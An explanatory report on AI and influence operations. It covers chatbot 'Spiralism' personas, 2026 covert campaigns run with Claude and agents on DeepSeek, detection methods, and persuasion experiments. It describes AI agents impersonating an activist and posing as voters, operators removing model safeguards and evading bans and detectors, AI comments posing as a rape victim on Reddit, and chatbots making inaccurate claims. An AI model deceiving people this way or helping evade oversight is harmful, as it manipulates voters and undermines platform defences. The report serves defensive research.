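The new personas had a religious tone. Alexander calls them "Spiralism" and credits Adele Lopez with the standard account. The chatbot describes, in flowery language, how the light of consciousness came out of the void to awaken it. It often adopts the spiral as its symbol and sometimes renames itself Nova. The user becomes the "Flamebearer", who must help it through an initiation so that the two can awaken other people and AIs, though the initiation never quite finishes. This mission could make the persona spread, since a user who believes in it has a reason to publish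 the conversation and try the same words on other chatbots. According to Astral Codex Ten, copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, converged on Spiralism with their users as go-betweens. Alexander also connects it with "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that grow out of long conversations with a chatbot.

Many people ended up with strikingly similar personas, which could mean either that the persona spread or that one model tended to produce it for anyone who talked to it long enough about consciousness. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Anthropic has acknowledged that two copies of Claude, left to talk about whatever they like, drift into discussions of cosmic bliss. In its experiment with an AI-run vending machine, staff sometimes woke to find that the agent running the shop and the agent supervising it had spent the night talking about "eternal transcendence". No user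 was carrying messages between them. On Moltbook, an agent spammed hundreds of posts with invitations to join a faith called Emergence, which Alexander regards as a bare version of Spiralism and which had no place for a Flamebearer.

The agents on Moltbook may not be an independent case, however, because they came later and their models could have learned about Spiralism from what people had written online. Outsiders also mainly see the conversations that users chose to publish, which are likely to be the most dramatic ones, and can't tell how many other users dropped the subject after a day. Alexander adds that he may be making vague poetry about flames sound like a more coherent doctrine than it is.

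A company with the chat logs could test much better whether people are passing the persona on. It could compare users who pasted in text from someone else's "awakened" chatbot with similar users who hadn't. If the persona then appeared more often for those who pasted the text, and the text also produced the persona on a different company's model, people would be passing it on. If the persona appeared just as often without the text, users would be separately encountering the same habit of the same model.

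## Have AI agents run real influence campaigns?

Operators ran covert influence campaigns with AI agents in 2026. Visitors to Moltbook knew the site was for machines, but these campaigns needed audiences to believe the accounts belonged to people. In the best-documented case, an Israeli firm gave a model control of about 1,000 social media accounts and let it choose what to post, though the firm says this was an experiment. AI played a much smaller role in most of the other known operations, and few of them found a real audience.

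### AI in the propaganda office

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude and that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Anthropic banned the Claude accounts of three users who worked in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies. They had asked Claude for doctrine manuals, invented personas, target databases and plans for a ministry, including arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Claude also turned security service bulletins into posts in six languages. People did the rest of the work. Dozens of activists in a "content factory" run from Mashhad repackaged official material under personas with no visible tie to the state, and the operation pushed it through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

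This is the lowest level of the scale that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues proposed, where people use a model to write and translate. A model that drafts a strategy also influences the means, but the officials could accept or discard each draft. The model mainly saved them labour. Anthropic thinks the planning would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

A Kenyan operator ran an even simpler campaign, asking for exactly 50 posts at a time that praised a minister who had stopped a rise in electricity prices and that looked like spontaneous comments. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that the political posts reached anyone beyond fake accounts and local influencers.

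Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. The operation it rated highest, at four, was barely automated. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts, posts and staff contracts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set up in 2017. The scripts reached listeners because the station already had a transmitter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had similarly reported in February that people who misuse its models typically combine them with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

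### Scripts, dashboards and a cloned activist

In Bangladesh, one person automated much more of the work. A script had Claude write 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts in each batch, and another script queued the finished videos on YouTube. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. But this was a workflow in Schluntz and Zhang's sense, because its steps were fixed in advance. Anthropic doesn't describe any part of it that would have reacted to viewers.

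Anthropic linked a larger operation, aimed at Malaysia, to an Istanbul technology company that sold the system as a service. Claude wrote much of the software, which managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and used census data and millions of voter records to target each of the country's 222 constituencies. New accounts behaved normally for a while before joining the campaign. A dashboard let the user set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. The dashboard showed figures in the millions, but Anthropic could not check them and saw no sign that the campaign had spread among real users.

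The case closest to an agent campaign involved an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. People who worked for its media outlets shared an agent called Viktor. Its memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection, so it could keep producing material without someone directing each session. They had Viktor copy a real activist's Telegram account. It read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, an operator told it in Persian that it was now him, and it then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of them realised. A committee still approved content and people chose the cause, but the model decided what to say to each contact, and the contacts had reason to trust the activist's name.

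One of the nine cases may have reached an institution. A user whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its list of trends that somebody delivered ghost-written testimony in a live session, but in its account of the case it describes this only as the goal and says it can't confirm the texts reached their audience.

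### Agents on models that nobody can switch off

Anthropic can see what its own customers ask for and ban them, but no AI company was in a position to stop the campaigns that The New York Times reported on 18 September 2026. According to the version in The Indian Express, operators in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this. US officials and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states, and two Israeli ones to private companies.

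According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report, officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. If so, the campaigns reached the third of the ladder's four levels, where agents run accounts and adjust with little supervision. But the officials spoke anonymously, and neither of the two campaigns since described in more detail fits the general account exactly.

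### The IntelEye accounts

IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company that former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded in 2023. In the fullest account of its activities, published by the Israeli news site Ynet, co-founder Maor Sellek confirmed that the firm had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that agents running on a DeepSeek model operated about 1,000 of them. The agents commented on posts and videos around the Israeli election and tried to start conversations with users. Some comments supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. Sellek said that the model chose the topics and texts without direct human involvement.

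IntelEye started the agents and supplied their accounts, so they did not do the most striking thing in the general description, which was to open accounts themselves. The model apparently decided what to talk about and how, which puts the case in the second degree of autonomy. Nobody has published what the agents remembered, whether they shared information or how they reacted to replies, so it's impossible to tell whether they were a swarm or a thousand separate commenters using the same model.

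Sellek denies that it was an influence campaign. He said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, meant to improve detection. He told The New York Times that the comments had not boosted engagement very well. He also conceded that the firm should have told the platforms it was running an experiment on them.

The comments on both sides of the argument fit this explanation, since a client who wanted Netanyahu to win probably wouldn't pay for attacks on him. They also fit an attempt to stir up an argument for engagement, or a trial of something the firm hoped to sell. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which it was. Whatever the motive, the people who replied to the accounts were arguing about a real election with software that they presumably took for other voters.

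Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not accept the explanation. Its spokesperson called the episode an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and said that automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes an unnamed Israeli operation that is probably not IntelEye, though the two look similar and some coverage connects them. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, whose operators had connected them to an AI service that wrote comments automatically. Meta lists the targets as France, Britain, Australia, Iran, the United States and three African countries, but not Israel. It also judged that the operators worked for several clients. The operation could belong to the second Israeli company in The New York Times's report.

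### Was there one Iranian network or two?

The officials were most worried about the Iranian campaign. The Indian Express describes accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year.

A month earlier, in August, Meta had announced the removal of an Iranian network. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, the network posed as activists, students and graphic designers living in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. It posted anti-Republican memes and tagged journalists and politicians, and about 79,400 accounts followed one or more of its Instagram pages. This is almost certainly the same network, although neither source states it. The personas, politics, tactics and number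 of followers all match. Meta had already removed a different Iranian network from Instagram by March, according to The Record (2026). That network mainly attacked Israel and American policy in the Middle East.

If it is the same network, the two reports differ on who ran it. Meta found 35 accounts, four on Facebook and 31 on Instagram, and said the operators used AI to make some of the content. A small team could run that many accounts by hand. Axios says the tactics weren't especially novel, whereas The New York Times called the campaigns the first of their kind. Both could be right. Intelligence agencies may know what software the operators used, which a platform can't easily see, and the agents may have had more accounts on X and TikTok. But the only public evidence for agents in the Iranian case is what unnamed officials said.

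Meta described the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators also privately messaged politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, but none agreed. A following of 79,400 is large for such an operation, but it doesn't necessarily mean the campaign had much influence. People follow meme accounts for the jokes, and few of the Heart of Texas page's many followers came to its rally in Houston.

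### How common are such campaigns?

Meta found that every covert network in its August report used generative AI, for uses ranging from profile pictures to automated production lines, and called this a marked change from a year earlier. But it had not seen adversaries use agents extensively at scale.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* also concludes that the operators of inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X have not widely adopted agents to open accounts, perhaps because they lack the skill or because X's defences are good enough. The contractor trained models to identify such accounts and compared their behaviour in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts were active for each country, with no steady growth, and the operators were reusing old accounts instead of creating new ones. The accounts' output halved over the period. The operators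 seem to use AI for pictures and translation. Pro-Russian accounts now write in a median of six languages, up from two.

This study could not have caught the campaigns described in The New York Times, though. It covers one platform and two countries, and only long-lasting accounts that at least sometimes promote Russia or China openly, so it excludes an agent posing as an American with opinions about American politics. Its main finding could also fit with the use of agents, because a careful operator would want them to post less, pause every night and write in more languages. The slowdown is stronger evidence against the flood of AI propaganda that many people had predicted than against the use of agents.

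Writing in October, after the newspaper's report, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. The IntelEye case is consistent with this, because people bought the accounts and chose the setting, and the campaign ended at about 1,000 accounts. The researchers expect mixed campaigns to come first. In these, software would write many versions of a message, and real influencers, activists or journalists would post the ones they liked from their established accounts. The researchers call this "cyborg" propaganda. It would solve the operators' hardest problem, reaching an audience, because known people already have one and new accounts don't.

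Experiments have shown that small models on ordinary computers can produce political messages cheaply, but to run a campaign an operator still needs accounts, local knowledge and a way to get noticed. In many African languages, the models write poorly and make cultural mistakes that could expose a fake persona.

### The American midterms

*Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, published by the Singapore broadcaster CNA nine days after the elections of 3 November 2026, reports that American intelligence agencies had found attempts by Russia, Iran and others, but that these appeared minimal and did not surge around election day. The analysis firm Graphika followed three groups of accounts with links to China and found that they drew attention mostly from their own circles. OpenAI had found an Iranian campaign that published about 100 articles under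 invented names from July 2025, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the vote.

One network posted much more. The security firm Alethea reported that Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, had used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X, with more than 1,000 bots to boost them. It targeted American, Israeli and French elections at the same time. Doppelgänger used the old method of repetition, so it is an exception to the general decline that Two Six measured.

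Voters were far more likely to see AI-made material from sources that identified themselves than from covert ones. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted nearly 300 AI-generated ads, most of them from Republicans, backed by more than $187 million. People commissioned these ads in the usual way.

The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes that AI disinformation is still not an election-disrupting problem and that voters are quite discerning. Investigators' findings fit the first conclusion, but the evidence doesn't establish the second, since people who never saw a post had no chance to judge it. A landslide would also hide any small effect of disinformation.

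Fewer people were also looking for these campaigns. The US government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened. AI companies set up their own election units, but social media firms had shrunk their safety teams. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some operations may come to light much later. The known campaigns are therefore a minimum. A very large campaign would probably have left some trace by now, but smaller ones could have gone unnoticed. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote a month before the vote that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion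 (DiResta, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, 2026).

### How platforms detect coordination

Software usually detects influence campaigns by looking for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, rather than by judging whether a single post is true. Two strangers who each post ten times a day at random moments will post in the same minute about twice a month. If two accounts do so sixty times a month, one person is probably running both. Real systems have to allow for the hours when people sleep and for events that prompt many people to post at once. They also compare wording, links and technical traces such as shared servers.

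A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for its network of about 70 fake news sites, but hardly anyone read them. Anthropic identified the network by noticing that the sites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other and all used the same hosting.

Language models make it harder to identify coordinated accounts by their wording, since each account can make the same point in different words. In 2023 Filippo Menczer of Indiana University and his colleagues found a network of more than a thousand bots on X that promoted cryptocurrency scams. Menczer writes in Salon that neither their own bot detector nor software for recognising AI-written text could tell the bots from people. The researchers found the network only because its careless programmers had let accounts occasionally post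 ChatGPT's apologies for refusing to write something. Operators can filter out such messages, or avoid them by using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

The accounts still have to work towards a common goal, which is harder to disguise. In the Israeli for-hire network that Meta removed, the comments varied with the post they answered, but all of them promoted the same few main accounts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Menczer's laboratory looks for such patterns in timing, how accounts move through a network and how their stories develop. But timing is becoming a weaker clue. Two Six found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts now post more slowly, and that more of the pro-Russian ones go silent for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep.

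Meta says detection by behaviour still works, because it found all the networks in its report through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. That is weak support, since the report can't include networks that these methods missed. The IntelEye accounts are better evidence because they were close to a planted test, although nobody had given permission for it. Meta says its automated systems caught most of them, so some got through. It hasn't said how long they lasted, and there are no comparable figures from X or TikTok.

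Outsiders can hardly check whether AI agents are running influence campaigns. Menczer writes that researchers no longer have the platform data they would need to detect and monitor them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest simulation as a partial substitute. Researchers would place AI agents in an artificial social network, with a realistic web of followers and a recommendation algorithm, and use the traces the agents leave to tune detectors. *IO Factory* (2026) is an early attempt to simulate a whole campaign, so that researchers can vary its design and see what evidence it leaves. Its audience is also simulated, though, and a detector tuned on simulated agents may miss real ones that behave differently.

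### Defences and what they cost

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues don't expect any defence to be foolproof. They want to make campaigns dearer and discovery more likely, and they offer several measures to be used together:

- Platforms would run detectors on live traffic all the time, with public audits, and researchers would get access to data in a form that protects privacy.
- Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from accounts likely to belong to a swarm.
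- Stronger proof of identity, such as cryptographic credentials, would make accounts harder to fake. People could still post anonymously once verified.
- Platforms would stop paying for engagement that swarms produce and would publish audited figures on bot traffic.
- Universities, charities and international bodies would share evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory".

The measures aimed at accounts and money look the most promising, because they work whatever model the operator uses. An AI company's ban can't stop operators who run open models, and even customers of closed models get around bans. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Agents also need accounts to post from, and these are easy to buy. IntelEye had no trouble acquiring 10,000, and Meta found a separate operation in Pakistan that had mass-produced about 575,000, apparently to let them age before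 use. Making accounts more expensive would hinder every kind of campaign.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that proof of identity reduces privacy. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and biometric checks create sensitive records. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if anyone can connect an account with a name. Hijackers can also take over verified accounts. Verified but anonymous posting is the compromise, but it depends on cryptography that lets people prove they are human without revealing who they are, and on users trusting it.

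Wrongly flagged people are a harder problem, because real protest often looks coordinated. Thousands may share one slogan within an hour because they agree with it. Real users also far outnumber agents, so even a low error rate affects many people. On a platform with 100 million real users and 10,000 agents, a detector that wrongly flags one real user in a thousand would flag 100,000 people and at most 10,000 agents. Investigators can reduce the error by looking at whole clusters of accounts, but Two Six's models, built with the help of human experts, had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts they labelled inauthentic was authentic. That error rate is acceptable for research but not for removing people's accounts during an election campaign. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account and provide a process for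 correcting mistakes. Detectors are also likely to err more in languages with little training data, so speakers of those languages could face both more false accusations and more undetected campaigns.

Swarms could misuse the defences against fake accounts by reporting their human critics as fake. Anthropic found that a Chinese operator, probably a contractor for state security, was already planning something similar, with mass complaints against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora.

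Governments are the most awkward part of the plan, since domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of manipulation. A government that could order platforms to remove "inauthentic" accounts could remove its opponents, or punish only the platforms it disliked. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also suggest defensive agents, which would answer a detected campaign with clearly labelled corrections, but they call this perhaps the most perilous measure and would accept it only with independent oversight and public criteria. The Malaysian platform is a good reason for such caution. Its operators presented it as a tool against disinformation and sought a contract with the national communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

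## How much can AI agents change what a person thinks or does?

The investigators who exposed the campaigns of 2026 could count accounts and followers, but they could not tell whether the followers had changed their minds. Researchers can measure this in experiments by asking participants for their opinions. Since 2024 they have paid tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a conversation of about ten minutes has often shifted opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift fades within months, though, and few people seem to want the conversation unless someone pays them for it.

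### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

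Models told only to be as persuasive as they could produced an effect of 8.3 points. Conversation seems to matter, because talking with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and for the newer GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but a gap of about three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

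People are harder to persuade when they have already picked a side. In the months before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and co-authors had 2,306 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature, December 2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people whose chatbot supported the candidate they opposed moved 2.3 to almost 4 points towards that candidate. This seldom changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 elections, the shift was about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue few voters had spent years arguing about.

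About a third of the American effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai compare these numbers with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison slightly overstates the chatbots' influence, since people who rate a candidate more warmly won't necessarily vote for them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more guarded, but it also means they had agreed to listen.

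### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying lots of facts and evidence worked best, raising the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would persuade the other person. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least a dozen possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models. A small one, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Operators who prefer models that nobody can switch off, like those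 in the last section, would therefore give up little persuasive power. Making models bigger mattered less, adding about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in computing power.

Personalising the arguments made surprisingly little difference. The researchers told some models what the participant thought and why, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party, but the average gain was 0.43 points and no method added more than one point. Much of the alarm about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to each voter, but on this evidence a generic argument with plenty of facts is nearly as persuasive.

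The models often got facts wrong. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to pile up information. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. In conversations using that combination, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, who worked on both the Science and the Nature experiments, told Science News that a chatbot with a quota of facts will "run out of good ones".

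False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more convincing. Lying only gives a persuader more material, but it carries no penalty because listeners can hardly tell. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

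### Chatbots against debating champions

That later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. In it, 6,923 British participants had 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points after choosing the issues themselves and doing about eight hours of paid research.

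The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The AI had been answering in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI match the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the gap between it and the coached debaters disappeared.

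This matters for covert campaigns because few people read 300-word replies under an Instagram video. An agent that comments there in two or three sentences is closer to the slowed-down AI, so it is probably about as skilled as a good human debater. A campaign that ran a thousand such agents around the clock would still have a large advantage, but it would come from their number and low cost.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of these people again, five to ten months after their conversations. Little of the effect of a single conversation remained. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People probably wouldn't keep up an answer for months just to please a researcher, so the remaining 1.9 points is some evidence that the original change was real.

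### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion is rather different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with an AI about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

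The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. In the second experiment, piling up facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies got the most signatures, at nearly 24. A simpler reason for the lack of correlation may be that every strategy worked fairly well, so there was little variation to explain.

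In the same study, opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. It may therefore be easier for an agent to get sympathisers to act than to win over opponents. Houston in 2016 fits this pattern, since the larger crowd already opposed the rally.

AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and set Claude Opus 4.6 against canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking with the AI and 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. An operator might not care, because a donation or signature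 still counts after the effect fades, unlike an opinion that fades before election day. However, all of these actions took little money or effort, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing a vote or joining a march.

### The Reddit experiment

Unlike the participants in these experiments, members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView had not signed up for a study. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts run with AI to post more than 1,700 comments on the forum without telling anyone there. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For one group of comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity,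 location and politics from their past posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them.

The researchers' draft paper reported that personalised AI comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, compared with roughly 3% for human comments. Its main claim was that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the reaction was furious because people had discussed personal matters with invented victims, nobody had consented, and the forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers had argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had checked every comment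 for harmful content before posting it.

The experiment is also weak evidence. A delta is a public courtesy on a forum for people who say they are open to persuasion, and nobody measured what they thought the next day. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the different kinds of AI comment, but the human comments were whatever people wrote, including quibbles and jokes. Falsely claiming to be a victim would presumably help a human persuade people too. The most trustworthy comparison is between personalised and generic AI comments, which did almost equally well, in line with the 0.43 points from the Science experiment.

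The test shows that people on a large forum will argue sincerely with an AI they think is a person. But the researchers reviewed each comment, so the software mostly just chose the wording. Someone running a real influence campaign would have no reason to be that careful.

### A paid participant and a person scrolling

Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on the topic, must reply at least twice, and give their opinion minutes later. People scrolling through a feed have made no such agreement. They look at a post for a second or two, among unrelated posts, and may then see others that contradict it.

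*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes two survey experiments with 10,417 people, in which a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a teacher or a real campaign advertisement. On one question about immigration, support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still 5 points higher about a month later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human, so a label alone may not protect people much.

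Chen and colleagues then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with the bot. One version offered $1. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that campaigns would gain about 57,000 votes if they showed the advertisement to 130 million Americans.

The study also estimates that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, against $100 with ordinary advertising. This comparison depends on assuming that the chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the survey, while advertising would keep only 1% of its measured effect, the lowest guess from the 12 experts consulted. With their median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot. Newer models that use more facts would probably be more persuasive than those in the study, which date from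 2024 and early 2025, but they would still have to get people to reply.

The best-known field evidence is dated, because people wrote the posts without language models. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked the survey answers of about 1,500 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 campaign. The 1% of users who saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's posts were mostly strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. The team found no effect on opinions or voting, but a sample of that size could miss a small effect. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which questions about candidates might not measure. Exposure this concentrated would still be a problem for any campaign, however well its agents write.

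### Is attention the real limit?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) give reasons to doubt that AI-generated misinformation will have much effect. They argue that false claims were already abundant and free before language models, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, partisan group that goes looking for such material reads most of it. Producing more would have little effect if those people already have all they want and everyone else has a fixed amount of attention. Better text would also have little effect if hardly anyone sees it, and reaching people has always been the expensive part of a campaign. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

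Their argument has held up fairly well. A follow-up, *Don't Panic Yet*, reviews the 2024 elections, in which the predicted flood of AI manipulation made little difference. It also cites a field experiment in which researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect that most people will go on reading little political news, and that AI will help mainly by making propaganda affordable for more groups. DiResta had similar doubts in October 2026.

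The persuasion experiments don't refute any of this, because the researchers paid participants for their attention. Sceptics can accept that chatbots are good at arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves write that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when someone wants to influence a whole population.

A hypothetical calculation shows how reach and persuasion combine. Meta counted 79,400 followers for the Iranian network. If 10% of them read a particular post and 2% of those readers changed their minds, 7,940 people would read it and about 159 would change their minds. The other rows use different figures.

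| What changes | Audience | Share reached | Share who change their minds | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 79,400 | 10% | 2 in 100 | 159 |
| Hardly anyone reads the post | 79,400 | 1% | 2 in 100 | 16 |
| Every follower reads it | 79,400 | 100% | 2 in 100 | 1,588 |
| It works like a real-life advertisement | 79,400 | 10% | 7 in 1,000 | 56 |
| It works like the most persuasive chatbot | 79,400 | 10% | 16 in 100 | 1,270 |
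| The agent holds a conversation instead | 79,400 | 0.9% | 13 in 100 | 93 |
| The audience is 10 million | 10,000,000 | 10% | 2 in 100 | 20,000 |

The advertisement row uses the experts' figure of 14% of a 5-point effect, and the conversation row uses the response rate and immediate effect that Chen and colleagues measured. The row for the most persuasive chatbot counts points on a scale as people, which is only roughly right.

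Doubling any of the three figures doubles the result, so audience size matters most because it can grow the most, by hundreds or thousands of times. The share of readers can rise tenfold at most, and the best persuasion measured, under ideal conditions, is about eight times the starting figure. Conversation makes the agent much more persuasive but reaches so few people that its total effect is smaller than an ordinary post's.

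The calculation covers one post, and a thousand posts would not change a thousand times as many minds, because mostly the same people would read them, as the experiment with 754 advertisements suggests. Followers of an anti-Republican meme page also tend to agree with it already, so 2 in 100 is probably too high, although they might be good targets for an appeal to sign or donate. The calculation also leaves out anyone those 159 people go on to influence.

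It also counts only changed minds, which may not be what the operator wants. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two Clemson University researchers describe tracking invented stories about the Ukrainian president from social media into Google searches. They think the Russian campaign behind the stories mostly tries to influence what people talk about. That requires a much smaller effect on each reader than changing their mind.

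### Agents that get to know people

In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that a chatbot might pose as a person, form relationships with many people at once and only then start to mislead them. They called this "entirely speculative". It is less speculative now that the agent Viktor has written to an Iranian activist's contacts in his name and IntelEye's agents have tried to start conversations with Israeli voters.

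Anthony Vinci, a former CIA case officer, warns in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* that AI agents can work on people as he worked on sources, through "sustained engagement", and that operators can now assign one to everybody. This would get round the limit on attention, since people keep reading messages from someone they like. Chen and colleagues, who were otherwise reassuring, also thought that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust them.

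There are reasons to take this seriously. Strangers wrote nearly all the messages in the experiments, and people respond more to those they know. Repeated contact could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade. But Vinci offers only an analogy with spying, not measurements, and a human case officer picks a few valuable targets who have something to gain. An agent that cold-messages thousands of people still has to get each of them to reply, and Chen and colleagues could barely get replies even when they offered money.

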